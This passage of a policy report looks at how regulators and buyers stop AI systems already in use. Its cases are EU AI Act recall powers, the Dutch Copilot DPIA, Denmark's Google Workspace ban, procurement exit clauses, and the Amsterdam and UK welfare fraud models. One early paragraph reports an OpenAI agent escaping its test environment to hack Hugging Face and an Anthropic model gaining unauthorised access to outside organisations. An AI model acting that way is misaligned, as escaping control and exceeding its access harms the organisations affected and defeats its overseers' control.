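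The Commission's power over general-purpose models does not depend on the high-risk dates. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate a model, restrict access to it and fine the provider up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Under Article 93, it can request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and it can fine a provider that refuses. Before making a request, the Commission may hold talks with the provider and make the provider's commitments binding.

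Recalling a popular model would be drastic, since thousands of other companies' products might stop working too. Companies have retired or held back models before, but by choice and on their own schedule.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. That summer, an OpenAI agent had escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Asked about the OpenAI incidents on 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that "in extreme cases" the Commission could "even recall AI models". The Commission had not publicly raised a recall in connection with specific incidents before, according to Cornelißen's *EU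 droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026).

*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported in October that the Commission was investigating both companies. They had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found these insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers the incidents, because it excludes testing before a system or model goes on the market. A recall would also be an unusual remedy for a model that has not yet been sold, though the Commission could still try to restrict its release.

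An open letter described in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) urges the Commission to follow its requests with evaluations and, if necessary, fines and removal from the market. Staffing may limit how fast the Commission can do so. The AI Office's safety unit has only about 40 people, according to a New York Times report summarised in the newsletter.

As of 5 December 2026, neither the Commission nor any national regulator is publicly known to have ordered a withdrawal or recall under the Act. That is weak evidence about how regulators will use these powers, since the high-risk duties have not started. Any order before those duties start is more likely to come under the Act's bans, which apply to old and new systems alike. Since 2 December 2026, the bans have also covered AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent, including systems whose providers have failed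 to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Other countries have 30 days to object to a regulator's measure against a banned practice, instead of the three months allowed in other cases.

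## Dutch universities and Danish schools: stopping a supplier's product under contract

Since 2018, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an EU law older than the AI Act, has let regulators stop software that is already in use, whether or not it involves AI. Dutch universities relied on a GDPR assessment when they negotiated with Microsoft over an AI assistant. In Denmark, the regulator banned Google's software from one town's schools, where pupils already used it every day.

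### How a DPIA can bind

Article 35 of the GDPR requires a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before an organisation processes personal data in a way likely to pose a high risk to people. The duty falls on the "controller", the organisation that decides why and how to use the data, which is usually the deployer. A supplier that handles the data only on the customer's instructions is a "processor". The DPIA must describe the processing, explain why it is necessary, and set out the risks and planned safeguards.

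If the risk would still be high with those safeguards, Article 36 requires the controller to consult the national data protection regulator before starting the processing. The regulator has eight weeks, or up to fourteen in complex cases, to advise in writing if it thinks the processing would break the law. It can also use its powers under Article 58, which include warnings, orders to correct the processing, a halt to data transfers outside the EU, and a temporary or permanent ban.

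This is stricter than the AI Act, which doesn't make deployers wait for the regulator's view. But a high risk is not illegal in itself, and a regulator normally has to find a breach of the GDPR before it can ban the processing. The controller also rates its own risk, so if it writes "medium" it doesn't have to consult the regulator. Regulators can correct this later by demanding an assessment of a product already in use and acting on what it contains.

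### Microsoft 365 Copilot in Dutch education

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. It drafts texts, summarises meetings and can search an organisation's internal documents. SURF, a cooperative that buys software for more than 120 Dutch education and research institutions, had the consultancy Privacy Company assess the paid education version in 2024. According to the IT news site Computable, the 213-page assessment identified four high risks and seven smaller ones.

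People could not get a full picture of the data Microsoft held about their use of Copilot, and their employers could not tell exactly what Microsoft collected to run the service. The other two concerns were how long Microsoft kept this data and whether Copilot's answers contained false statements about real people. SLM's *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024) mainly attributes these problems to Microsoft's lack of openness about its processing. SLM manages the Dutch government's dealings with Microsoft, Google and Amazon, and worked on the assessment with SURF. It had repeatedly asked Microsoft for remedies, but Microsoft had made no concrete commitments by 18 December 2024.

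SURF advised school boards not to use Copilot for the time being and said it would lift the advice if Microsoft dealt with the four high risks (PONT Data&Privacy, *SURF advises against using Microsoft 365 Copilot for now*, 2024). SLM concluded that government bodies could not yet use Copilot lawfully, but let small pilots continue if they had enough supervision and were not intended to process personal data. IBD (2025), the information security service for Dutch municipalities, limited its advice to personal data. It saw little or no risk in having Copilot write a short text about a local event.

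None of this advice was binding. *Balancing big tech demands, community & values*, by SURF staff Meulenkamp and Kappetijn (2025), lists among its principles that a DPIA is advice and that institutions remain responsible. But a university wanting to go ahead would have had to explain in its own DPIA how it had reduced four risks that SURF had publicly rated as high. If it couldn't, Article 36 would have required it to consult the regulator first.

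Eindhoven University of Technology had been testing Copilot with 50 employees since May 2024. According to *Experts raise privacy concerns about Microsoft 365's Copilot*, an article in the university's news magazine Cursor, its privacy team planned to work out under what conditions the pilot could continue. The university would not offer Copilot more widely until SURF's talks with Microsoft had produced a result.

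SLM also began a wider study of Copilot's effects on fundamental rights, using a Dutch method designed for algorithms. It halted the study because the method did not suit a general-purpose assistant. No law required the study, so stopping it had no legal effect. But a law that makes a product's use depend on such a study also has to specify what happens when the assessor can't reach a result.

### What Microsoft changed

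Microsoft answered the four concerns in a letter with a deadline of 4 April 2025. Belghmidi's *Microsoft commitments to M365 Copilot DPIA* reproduces the letter. Microsoft promised to keep diagnostic data for no more than 18 months, with exceptions for security and legal needs. It also promised a guide to help people read the data they received on request, and a more detailed account of what it collected. Its commitments on accuracy were weaker, mostly to "discuss" and "investigate" possible approaches. Microsoft added that it expected SLM to amend the DPIA to show that the concerns "have been addressed".

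In September 2025 the assessors lowered two of the four high risks to low and the other two to medium, according to Privacy Company's *Update DPIA on Microsoft 365 Copilot for education* (2025). The medium risks were inaccurate personal data in Copilot's answers and the 18-month storage period, which the assessors considered excessive even though Microsoft had kept to the limit in its letter.

PPC Land's *SURF downgrades Microsoft Copilot education risks to medium while privacy concerns persist* (2025) describes an example of the accuracy problem from their tests. When asked about international data transfers, Copilot suggested five recent scientific papers with different titles but the same source reference. Microsoft planned interface changes to encourage users to check answers, but these were confidential and not yet in the product. It had also added a "Workplace Harms" filter, meant to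 stop Copilot from judging employees from their messages, but had published only four sentences about the filter's purpose.

SURF then dropped its advice against using Copilot and recommended caution instead. It wanted institutions to weigh each type of use, write a policy on generative AI, block Copilot's access to the Bing search engine and monitor the quality of the output. The low ratings assume that institutions take the recommended measures, so a university that switched Copilot on in September 2025 without them would have faced higher risks than the ratings suggested.

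The latest reassessment left the advice and the two medium risks unchanged, according to *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), an update of 27 May 2026 by Microsoft's public sector lead in the Netherlands. Microsoft maintains that Copilot complies with the GDPR on both points, because users are supposed to check its answers and Microsoft needs the diagnostic data to keep the service secure and working. Privacy Company had warned in 2025 that the medium risks could become high again if Microsoft did too little.

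During the roughly nine months that the negative advice lasted, Microsoft improved its documentation and limited its data storage. SURF's compliance team had ten employees, so its influence probably came from the institutions it buys for. The advice was also easy to follow, because an institution that had Copilot only in a pilot could keep working in Word and Outlook without it.

### Google in Helsingør's schools

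Schools in the Danish town of Helsingør (Elsinore) had no such easy alternative. Their pupils used Chromebooks, which are laptops that run Google's operating system, and Google Workspace, a set of online programs for writing, email and storage. Workspace is cloud software, not an AI system, but the case is relevant because the regulator intervened when a public service already depended on the product. An AI regulator would face the same situation with many deployed systems.

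In 2019 a father complained that his child's school had given the child a YouTube account without his knowledge. Such accounts could show a pupil's name, school and class to other users. According to *Danish DPA Banned the Use of Google Chromebooks and Google Workspace* (Corrales Compagnucci, 2024), the municipality replied that the risk was low and that it had no duty to carry out a DPIA. In September 2021 the Danish data protection regulator, Datatilsynet, ordered the municipality to assess the risks anyway.

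The municipality's own documents then led to the ban. They showed that Google's staff outside the EU could access pupils' data when giving technical support, and that encryption would not prevent this because Google held the keys. The municipality considered it unlikely that US authorities would ever ask for the data. Datatilsynet disagreed with this view of the risk, and also found that the municipality had not properly assessed whether Google might use the data for its own purposes.

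On 14 July 2022 Datatilsynet banned the municipality from using Workspace until it had done an adequate impact assessment and brought the processing into line with the GDPR. The regulator's English summary on the European Data Protection Board's website, *The Danish DPA imposes a ban on the use of Google Workspace* (2022), quotes its IT security specialist Allan Frank praising the municipality's "great and skilled work" in mapping the data. Helsingør had until 3 August to stop the processing and delete data already transferred. Datatilsynet upheld the ban on 18 August.

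The lawyers Toxværd and Øhrgaard report in *Chromebook-sagen fem vigtige pointer om cloudtjenester* that pupils could not use their laptops at school. They warn that abandoning cloud software after a regulator's order brings massive costs and critical interruptions. Other municipalities had bought the same equipment and could expect the same order.

Datatilsynet suspended the ban on 8 September 2022, eight weeks after imposing it. In DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet fjerner forbud mod Chromebooks i Helsingør*, Frank explained that the municipality could have two months to solve the problems with its suppliers because it had now admitted and described them. The regulator also mentioned that it had found similar problems elsewhere. It did not publicly give the disruption to lessons as a reason, though someone there had probably considered it.

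The two months turned into almost two years, as the dates in Datatilsynet's *Brug af Google Chromebooks og Workspace for Education* (2024) show.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8 September 2022 | Datatilsynet suspends the ban and gives Helsingør four orders, due on 3 November |
| By 24 October 2022 | It gives the same orders to 52 other municipalities |
| 4 November 2022 | It extends the suspension while it reviews their documents, and expects to finish by the end of the year |
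| 30 June 2023 | The municipalities' association, KL, sends its final answer with 32 annexes, after several postponements and a reminder |
| 30 January 2024 | Datatilsynet orders all 53 municipalities to stop passing on pupils' data unlawfully |
| 1 August 2024 | Deadline for complying with that order |

The four orders of 2022 required each municipality to correct its contract, map all data flows, update its DPIA and give dates for fixing anything still unlawful. If the new DPIA showed further high risks that the municipality couldn't reduce, it had to consult the regulator under Article 36.

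The January 2024 order was narrower than the original ban. Datatilsynet accepted that schools could give Google the data it needed to provide the service and keep it secure. But the law on public schools did not allow schools to give Google pupils' data to improve its products, measure the performance of its browser and operating system, or develop new features. The municipalities could comply by cutting off those data flows, by getting Google to stop using the data for those purposes, or by having parliament pass a law permitting it. Anyone who ignored the order risked a fine or up to six months in prison.

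Suppliers and industry representatives objected in an open letter, *Vi skal finde en vej frem fra Chromebook-sagen* (2024). They feared that the decision would have far-reaching, unintended effects on the quality of public IT. Datatilsynet had already rejected one version of this argument, ruling that neither a product's usefulness nor its supplier's market position excuses a breach.

In June 2024 KL announced an agreement under which Google would stop using pupils' data for the disputed purposes. The regulator later confirmed that the municipalities had complied, according to DK Nyt's *Datatilsynet godkender Chromebook-løsning* (2024). The regulator still wanted clearer contract terms and had not finished examining the other companies that process data for Google.

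For almost two years after the suspension, schools could keep passing pupils' data to Google for purposes that the regulator eventually found unlawful. But the intervention changed the product's terms for 53 municipalities, which one town could hardly have achieved alone. The municipalities might have got the same result sooner if Datatilsynet had kept its original two-month deadline, but only if Google had given way before the schools did.

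The case also gave municipalities mixed incentives to assess honestly. Datatilsynet based its ban on Helsingør's careful documents, then suspended the ban because of the municipality's later admissions. Municipalities that had assessed nothing could keep using the same software throughout the summer of 2022. Datatilsynet held that all of them should have done the assessment before they started using the software, which makes the difference in treatment less unfair.

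### What the contract can prevent

A regulator's order determines whether the customer may use a product, but not what the customer owes the supplier. Software contracts often run for several years and charge a fee for leaving early. The customer can usually end the contract if the supplier breaks it, but a product can do everything the contract promises and still fail an impact assessment. Unless the contract lets the customer leave after a failed assessment, the supplier may claim the remaining fees as compensation. A legal ban might excuse the customer from paying, depending on national law and the contract's wording. A customer that signed before doing a compulsory assessment would have a weaker case, since it could have discovered the problem before signing.

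The Danish schools' contracts with Google covered Workspace and the management of the Chromebooks, but not the operating system and browser. Those came under Google's general terms, which were between Google and each pupil, with the parents, rather than the municipality. The municipalities therefore had no agreement through which to control part of the software they had chosen. Datatilsynet also warned that the contracts were so complex that a municipality could overlook the consequences of a small change.

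Testing can be difficult too. Privacy Company intercepted Copilot's network traffic and found 208 types of diagnostic event, but this method reveals only what the program sends. To find out why a model treats one group worse than another, an assessor may need to run thousands of test cases or examine the training data. Suppliers can refuse on grounds of trade secrecy, or because their licence terms forbid such tests. Refusal can be reasonable, since a competitor could learn a lot from the results. Binding the assessor to secrecy could protect the supplier's interests, but the contract must still give the assessor access.

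Moving the data to another product is a further obstacle. A benefits office may be able to export its claimants' files but not the software's past scores, the settings its staff have built up, or a model the supplier has adapted to the office's cases. Without the past scores, the office may be unable to tell which decisions to reopen.

### Clauses that make it easier to stop

Datatilsynet advised public bodies to put the safeguards from their risk assessment into the tender. It did not consider a single line requiring the product to comply with data protection law to be enough. Several model texts for buying AI now go into more detail.

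M-25-22, the companion to the US memo that set the comply-or-stop deadline, covers the purchase of AI. It tells agencies to seek terms that let them monitor a system's performance, take their data and models elsewhere, and get notice before the supplier adds new AI features. A notice requirement would have helped with Copilot's Workplace Harms filter. The memo applies to new tenders from autumn 2025 and to later renewals, so an older contract can continue without these terms until renewal. Unlike most customers, US agencies can normally leave a contract at any time if they pay for the work done and reasonable costs.

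In March 2026 the General Services Administration proposed a standard AI clause for products that agencies buy through its main purchasing catalogue. Under the draft, the government would own its data and any custom work, and the supplier could not use the data to train other models. The draft also built on a 2025 presidential order that makes suppliers of language models pay the shutdown costs if an agency ends the contract because the model breached the administration's "unbiased AI" principles. Those principles concern factual accuracy and political neutrality, so a fraud-screening tool that wrongly flags disabled claimants might not breach them, in which case the agency would bear the cost of stopping it.

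The EU's model contractual clauses for AI procurement, updated in 2025, follow the AI Act more closely. They come in a full version for high-risk systems and a lighter one for others. They require the supplier to document the system, help the buyer with its assessments, allow audits and correct a system that does not meet the agreed requirements. But they leave payment and liability to the main contract, so a buyer must separately negotiate the right to end the contract without a fee.

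### The price of leaving

A hypothetical contract shows how much such a term can be worth. A university rents software for four years, at €50,000 a month, to rank applications for student hardship grants. After one year, a DPIA finds a high risk that the supplier can't remove. Under the standard contract, the university owes 60 percent of the remaining fees if it leaves early, and the supplier wants €120,000 to convert the university's records into a usable format. Staff would have to rank applications by hand for six months, at €40,000 a month.

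An exit clause would let the university stop paying as soon as it suspended the software, leave without a fee if the supplier had not removed the risk within three months, and get its records free in a standard format. Suppose the supplier asks €2,000 more a month for this clause.

| Cost | Without the clause | With the clause |
|---|---|---|
| Higher price during the first year (12 × €2,000) | €0 | €24,000 |
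| Early termination fee (60% of 36 × €50,000) | €1,080,000 | €0 |
| Converting the records | €120,000 | €0 |
| Ranking applications by hand (6 × €40,000) | €240,000 | €240,000 |
| **Total** | **€1,440,000** | **€264,000** |

The €600,000 in basic fees for the first year is a sunk cost, so it appears in neither column. The university has budgeted €1.8 million for the remaining three years. Without the clause, leaving would use up all but €360,000 of that. What is left may not buy a replacement, so a manager has a strong financial reason to decide that the risk is tolerable. Even waiting three months for a repair would cost €150,000 in fees for software that nobody is allowed to use.

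The clause saves €1,176,000 if the software fails its assessment after a year, and costs €96,000 over four years if it never fails. If that assessment is the only point at which the university might leave, the clause pays for itself on average when the chance of failure, *p*, satisfies:

*p* × 1,176,000 > (1 − *p*) × 96,000

This is true if *p* is above about 7.5 percent. A university that thinks failure is less likely than that might still want the clause, because it would give the DPIA's author less reason to worry about the cost of a bad finding.

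A supplier could reasonably object that a university that regretted its purchase might look for an assessor willing to find a high risk, much as a New York agency could have chosen the test that suited it. The contract should therefore name an independent assessor and define the finding that allows the university to end the contract. Large suppliers may still refuse to change their standard terms for one customer, so customers have good reason to negotiate jointly, as SURF and KL did.

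Even with a generous exit clause, the university would have to pay the €240,000 for manual work, and that figure assumes it still has staff who can do the work. Helsingør's pupils would have been without their laptops in August 2022 whatever the contract had said about fees. To keep lessons going, the schools would have needed other software or printed materials ready before the ban.

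## Welfare fraud models in Amsterdam and Britain: bias found, opposite decisions

A welfare office that stops using a fraud model is usually better placed than Helsingør's schools were, because caseworkers can decide which applications look suspicious. Amsterdam went back to relying on caseworkers in 2023 after finding bias in a model it was trying out. Britain's welfare department found that one of its models singled out some groups more often than others, and kept using it. No rule required either of them to shut down a model after such a finding.

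### How Amsterdam built Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing its model, Smart Check, in 2019, the year a scandal broke over the Dutch government's use of an algorithm to look for childcare benefit fraud. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or migrants' children, and the government resigned over it in 2021. According to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), the city wanted to avoid repeating the national government's mistakes.

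Normally a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit the home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the first screening, so that investigators would look into fewer people and find errors in a larger share of cases. The city expected to save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

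Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* by Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom that obtained the model through a public records request. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the city ran the journalists' tests itself and sent them the totals.

Smart Check was an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model whose users can see how each input affects the score. It had 15 inputs, including the applicant's assets, earlier benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out nationality, gender and age, and tried to avoid inputs that could stand in for them, such as postcodes. The model marked any application that scored above 0.56 as worth investigating.

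The model was trained on about 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had been quicker to suspect one group, the model could reproduce that bias. The past cases also differed from typical applications, since more than half were labelled "investigation worthy", while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

### The first test and the correction

The city first ran the model on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Experts then re-examined the flagged cases to see which flags were justified, with no consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports gives these results for the original model.

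| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share flagged among those with nothing to investigate | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model was biased against non-Dutch applicants by every measure except the second, which showed bias against Dutch applicants because flags on them were more likely to be mistakes. The city chose the third measure, the share of all applicants wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

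The drawback of that choice was that flags could be wrong more often for one group than for the other. The third figure is the first multiplied by the second, so if two groups are flagged at different rates, their third figures can be equal only if their second figures differ. For example, if the model had still flagged 53 percent of non-Dutch applicants but wrongly flagged only 13.7 percent of all non-Dutch applicants, about 26 percent of those flags would have been wrong, compared with nearly 40 percent for Dutch applicants.

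By the city's measure, the model wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants about 30 percent more often than Dutch ones, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. In response, the data scientists reweighted the training data, changing how much each past case influenced the model. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had deserved investigation and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants.

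The correction removed most of the nationality gap in the test data. The team did not try to correct other gaps, and the one between full-time parents and other applicants grew. Internal tests suggested that the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at picking out applications that deserved scrutiny.

### The advice the city did not take

Amsterdam had the project assessed repeatedly. The city's entry in a public register of algorithms, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection impact assessment, a human rights assessment and an AI impact assessment, among others. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

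The Participation Council, a 15-member advisory body that includes welfare recipients, called for an end to the experiment in March 2022, two months before the first bias results, because it affected fundamental rights. Only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent, so the council considered it disproportionate to score everyone. The city had first presented the plan to the council in autumn 2021 and later dropped some inputs, including age, at its suggestion. Openresearch.amsterdam's *Slimme Check* (2024) describes the council's input on the design as valuable but does not mention the call to end the experiment in its summary.

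Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, objected to the correction itself. He argued that equal error rates for migrants as a whole could hide a higher rate for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular postcodes. Testing every combination is difficult because the groups soon become too small to give reliable results.

### The live pilot

The register dates the pilot to April to July 2023, while Lighthouse Reports puts it between June and August. The model screened nearly 1,600 real applications. An employee still checked whether each flagged application deserved an investigation, and other staff made the final decision on benefits.

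| | Nationality | Sex |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, before the pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women more often |
| Original model, test | Wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants 30% more often | Wrongly flagged men 14% more often |
| Corrected model, test | Little difference | Still wrongly flagged men more often |
| Corrected model, pilot | Wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often | Wrongly flagged women 22% more often |

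The model was also supposed to reduce the number of investigations but increased it, and it was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. Neither the register entry nor Lighthouse Reports' written account gives the number of investigations. The journalists think the cut-off score was too low, which the city could have fixed easily. They found the reversal of the bias harder to explain.

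Chance may account for some of the gap between women and men. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 15 percent of the men and 18.3 percent of the women. Women would then be wrongly flagged 22 percent more often, but the difference would be about 1.8 times its standard error, just below the usual threshold for significance. If the rates were 25 and 30.5 percent, the relative gap would be the same, but the difference would be about 2.5 times its standard error, which is significant. A longer trial would have made the result clearer, and the project's manager, Paul de Koning, wanted another 12 months. He accepted that the city could not rule out that the model discriminated.

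In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the politician in charge of social affairs, told the city council, "I have decided to stop the pilot." A few months later he explained that it would have been very difficult to justify a pilot in which the algorithm "contained enormous bias", and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* mentions growing political pressure and dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024.

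The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on staff and development, plus €35,000 on Deloitte's contract. It has kept the register entry online, now marked "out of use". The entry still describes the model as fairer and more effective than staff, and does not give the pilot's results.

### Britain's model for benefit advances

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low incomes. New claimants can request an advance, a loan to live on until their first payment. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) used to require a face-to-face appointment first. Auditors estimated in 2020 that, after the DWP let people apply online, fraudsters made about 100,000 false requests in 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million.

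The department introduced a machine learning model in 2021–22 as one of several new controls. The model scores the fraud risk of each request for an advance and sends the riskiest to an employee, who approves or refuses them. The department mixes in some randomly chosen requests and does not tell the employee which ones the model picked or how it scored them. This makes it harder for staff to simply follow the model.

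In February 2024 the department analysed whether the model treated groups fairly. Computer Weekly's *DWP ‘fairness analysis’ reveals bias in AI fraud detection system* reports that the analysis found statistically significant disparities by age, disability, marital status and nationality, both in whom the model referred and in the outcomes of those referrals. *DWP’s annual report leaves many questions about AI and automation unanswered*, by the legal charity Public Law Project, says the department's annual report told Parliament only that the results did not present "any immediate concerns". The charity obtained the analysis under freedom-of-information law later in 2024.

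Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which examines government spending, then concluded that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". The department promised to publish its bias analysis, as Public Law Project's *DWP needs to assess bias in its automated systems says committee* reports.

### What the published analysis found

The department kept that promise in July 2025 by publishing *Universal Credit Advances Model* (DWP, 2025), which covers the year to March 2025. It compares each group with a reference group on the chance of being referred and the chance that staff then refused the advance. A figure of 2 means twice as likely. The department counts a referral as correct if staff refused the advance.

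| Group | Reference group | Chance of referral | Chance that a referral was correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
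| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The figure of 49 is less worrying than the results for people aged 55 to 65, because people over 65 can rarely claim Universal Credit and made up only 0.1 percent of the data. The model referred people aged 55 to 65 almost three times as often as the reference group, but staff were much less likely to agree with those referrals.

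The department considers a result good if both figures move in the same direction, since a group with more fraud should get more referrals. The model did well by this standard on couples and illness but badly on older claimants and foreign nationals. The standard is lenient because it doesn't take into account how far each figure moves. For example, the model referred couples nearly as often as single people, although referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be correct.

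Amsterdam's measure gives a different result. The British document contains only ratios, so the figures here assume that the model refers 100 of every 10,000 people in each reference group and that 30 of those referrals are correct. On those assumptions, it wrongly refers 70 of every 10,000 UK nationals and about 161 of every 10,000 non-UK nationals, or 2.3 times as many. That gap is larger than any reported above for Amsterdam's original model, though the groups are not the same. The model also wrongly refers about 231 of every 10,000 people aged 55 to 65 and 77 of every 10,000 members of couples. The result for couples depends on the assumption that 30 percent of referrals are correct, but the ratio for non-UK nationals stays at about 2.3 or above whatever the true percentage is.

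The 2025 analysis measured only one legally protected characteristic, age, which was fewer than in 2024, because too few of the people referred had answered the department's optional equality questions. The illness question does not match the legal definition of disability, and nationality alone is not a protected characteristic. Amnesty International told MPs that the department may have built systems that nobody can test for discrimination.

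### Why the department carried on

The department saw "minimal concerns of discrimination" and called continued use of the model reasonable and proportionate. Its main argument was that a person always makes the decision. It added that the model was about three times as good at finding fraud as random selection, and that legitimate applicants the model referred typically waited only one extra day. The department also has a duty to protect public money. It promised to retrain the model to reduce the disparities for age and nationality, and then test it again.

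A day's delay is less of a burden than a home visit by an Amsterdam investigator, so the same gap in error rates does less harm in Britain. But one day is the median delay only among people whose advance the department eventually approved. It excludes people wrongly refused by staff, perhaps because they could not prove their circumstances in time.

The direct savings were modest. Schofield (2025), in *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, a letter from the department's top civil servant, put them at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 refused requests. Government Transformation's *DWP turns to tech to tackle benefit fraud* gives £4.4 million. Schofield credits the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud. Trendall (2026) reports in *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* that the department has not disclosed what the model cost,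 so outsiders cannot tell whether it pays for itself.

The model was still in use in April 2026, when Trendall reported that the department would publish details of the retraining in an assessment of the model's effectiveness. In September the Public Accounts Committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) about that assessment. The IMA, a watchdog for the rights of EU citizens in Britain, had closed its own inquiry in August without taking action. It explained in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) that classified information had satisfied it that the model did not use nationality "or similar" as a risk factor. This is only partly reassuring, since Amsterdam's original model did not use nationality either.

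In October an MP asked how many claims AI had referred for investigation, and what the results were for different groups. The minister answered, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that the department does not use AI to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". She gave no figures and did not mention the advances model, which sends requests to an employee for review. In November the department was testing another model to choose Universal Credit claims for review, according to International Business Times UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026).

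### Why the outcomes differed

| | Amsterdam | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Bias and poor accuracy in a live pilot | Unequal referrals, and fewer correct ones for some groups |
| Decision-maker | A politician answerable to the city council | The department that runs the model |
| Publicity | City released the model and its documents on request | Department released its first analysis only after a freedom-of-information request |
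| Stage | Pilot with nearly 1,600 applications | In routine national use |
| Savings | €2.4 million a year expected | Less than £5 million in three years |
| Result | Stopped | Kept, with a promise to retrain |

The simplest explanation for the opposite decisions is that Amsterdam's model did not work, while the British department believed that its own did. Amsterdam's model was biased and also failed to reduce investigations, so the city gave up little by stopping it. Groot Wassink gave bias as his reason, but he never had to decide whether to stop a biased model that caught far more errors than his staff did.

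How far each model had been deployed probably mattered too. Amsterdam still had caseworkers doing the first screening, whereas Britain would have had to find another way to check some of the 1.4 million advances it pays in a year. But systems already in use can still be stopped. According to the Pulitzer Center story, Rotterdam suspended a biased welfare fraud model it was already using, and Amsterdam and Leiden gave up a crude scorecard first deployed more than 20 years ago. All three cities are Dutch, however, and the childcare scandal may have made their politicians unusually cautious.

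The size of the savings does not fully explain the opposite decisions, because Amsterdam gave up a larger hoped-for annual saving than the British model actually delivered. British officials may have been thinking of later models. UKAuthority's *NAO raises questions over DWP use of machine learning* reports that the department was spending about £70 million on advanced analytics and hoped to save £6.1 billion by 2030–31. Stopping the first model over bias could have cast doubt on the rest of the programme. Officials may also have been reluctant to write off money already spent.

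Publicity had different effects in Amsterdam and Britain. Groot Wassink expected criticism and acted before it came. The British department decided in private, and later pressure led it to publish more and promise retraining, but not to stop using the model. Its public description of the system, DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model*, requires retraining if a fairness assessment finds disparities, but sets no point at which the department must stop using the model.

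Amsterdam and Britain differed in all of these ways at once, so the two cases cannot show which difference was decisive. Britain's newer models could provide a better comparison. Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* found disparities in several models that the department was still piloting. If the department drops one of them for bias but keeps the advances model, the stage of deployment will look more important, because the same department will have made both decisions.

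### Are caseworkers any fairer?

Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, objected to the city's decision on the grounds that stopping a biased model may return the work to biased people. The city's own analysis had found bias in the old process too. Jiahao Chen, an ethical-AI consultant, asks why AI systems should have to meet a higher standard than human staff.

The pilot results weaken this objection, which would have been strong on the test data alone. The corrected model treated groups more equally than caseworkers did in the test data, but in the pilot it made more of its mistakes about women and Dutch nationals, as caseworkers had, and it flagged more people overall. Going back to caseworkers therefore probably reduced the number of needless investigations, even if the same groups still bore more of them. A higher cut-off score might have achieved the same reduction.

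The pilot could not show whether the caseworkers or the model were more biased. Lighthouse Reports explains that the model had fully replaced the old screening, so there were no human choices from the same months to compare it with. The Pulitzer Center story describes a human reviewing each application alongside the model, but reports no comparison of their error rates. In a fairer trial, caseworkers and the model would have screened the same applications separately, and experts would have checked a random sample of both sets of results, including applications that neither had flagged.

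Britain has not published a comparison of the model with caseworkers choosing whom to check. It compares the model with random selection, which gives every applicant the same chance of a check. If the model was 2.9 times as effective throughout the three years, the same number of random checks would have stopped about 2,400 false requests instead of 7,000. If the average value of a request was the same, the model saved at most about £3.3 million more than random checks would have, before subtracting its cost. Some people would give up that saving to avoid checking foreign nationals more than twice as often.

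The British figures also depend on the employees' judgment being correct. If employees refuse foreign nationals too readily, some wrong referrals count as correct and the model looks fairer than it is. The department could check this by having a second employee review a sample of the same requests without knowing the first decision or the applicant's nationality. Amsterdam promised a report on bias among its caseworkers but had postponed it several times by mid-2025.

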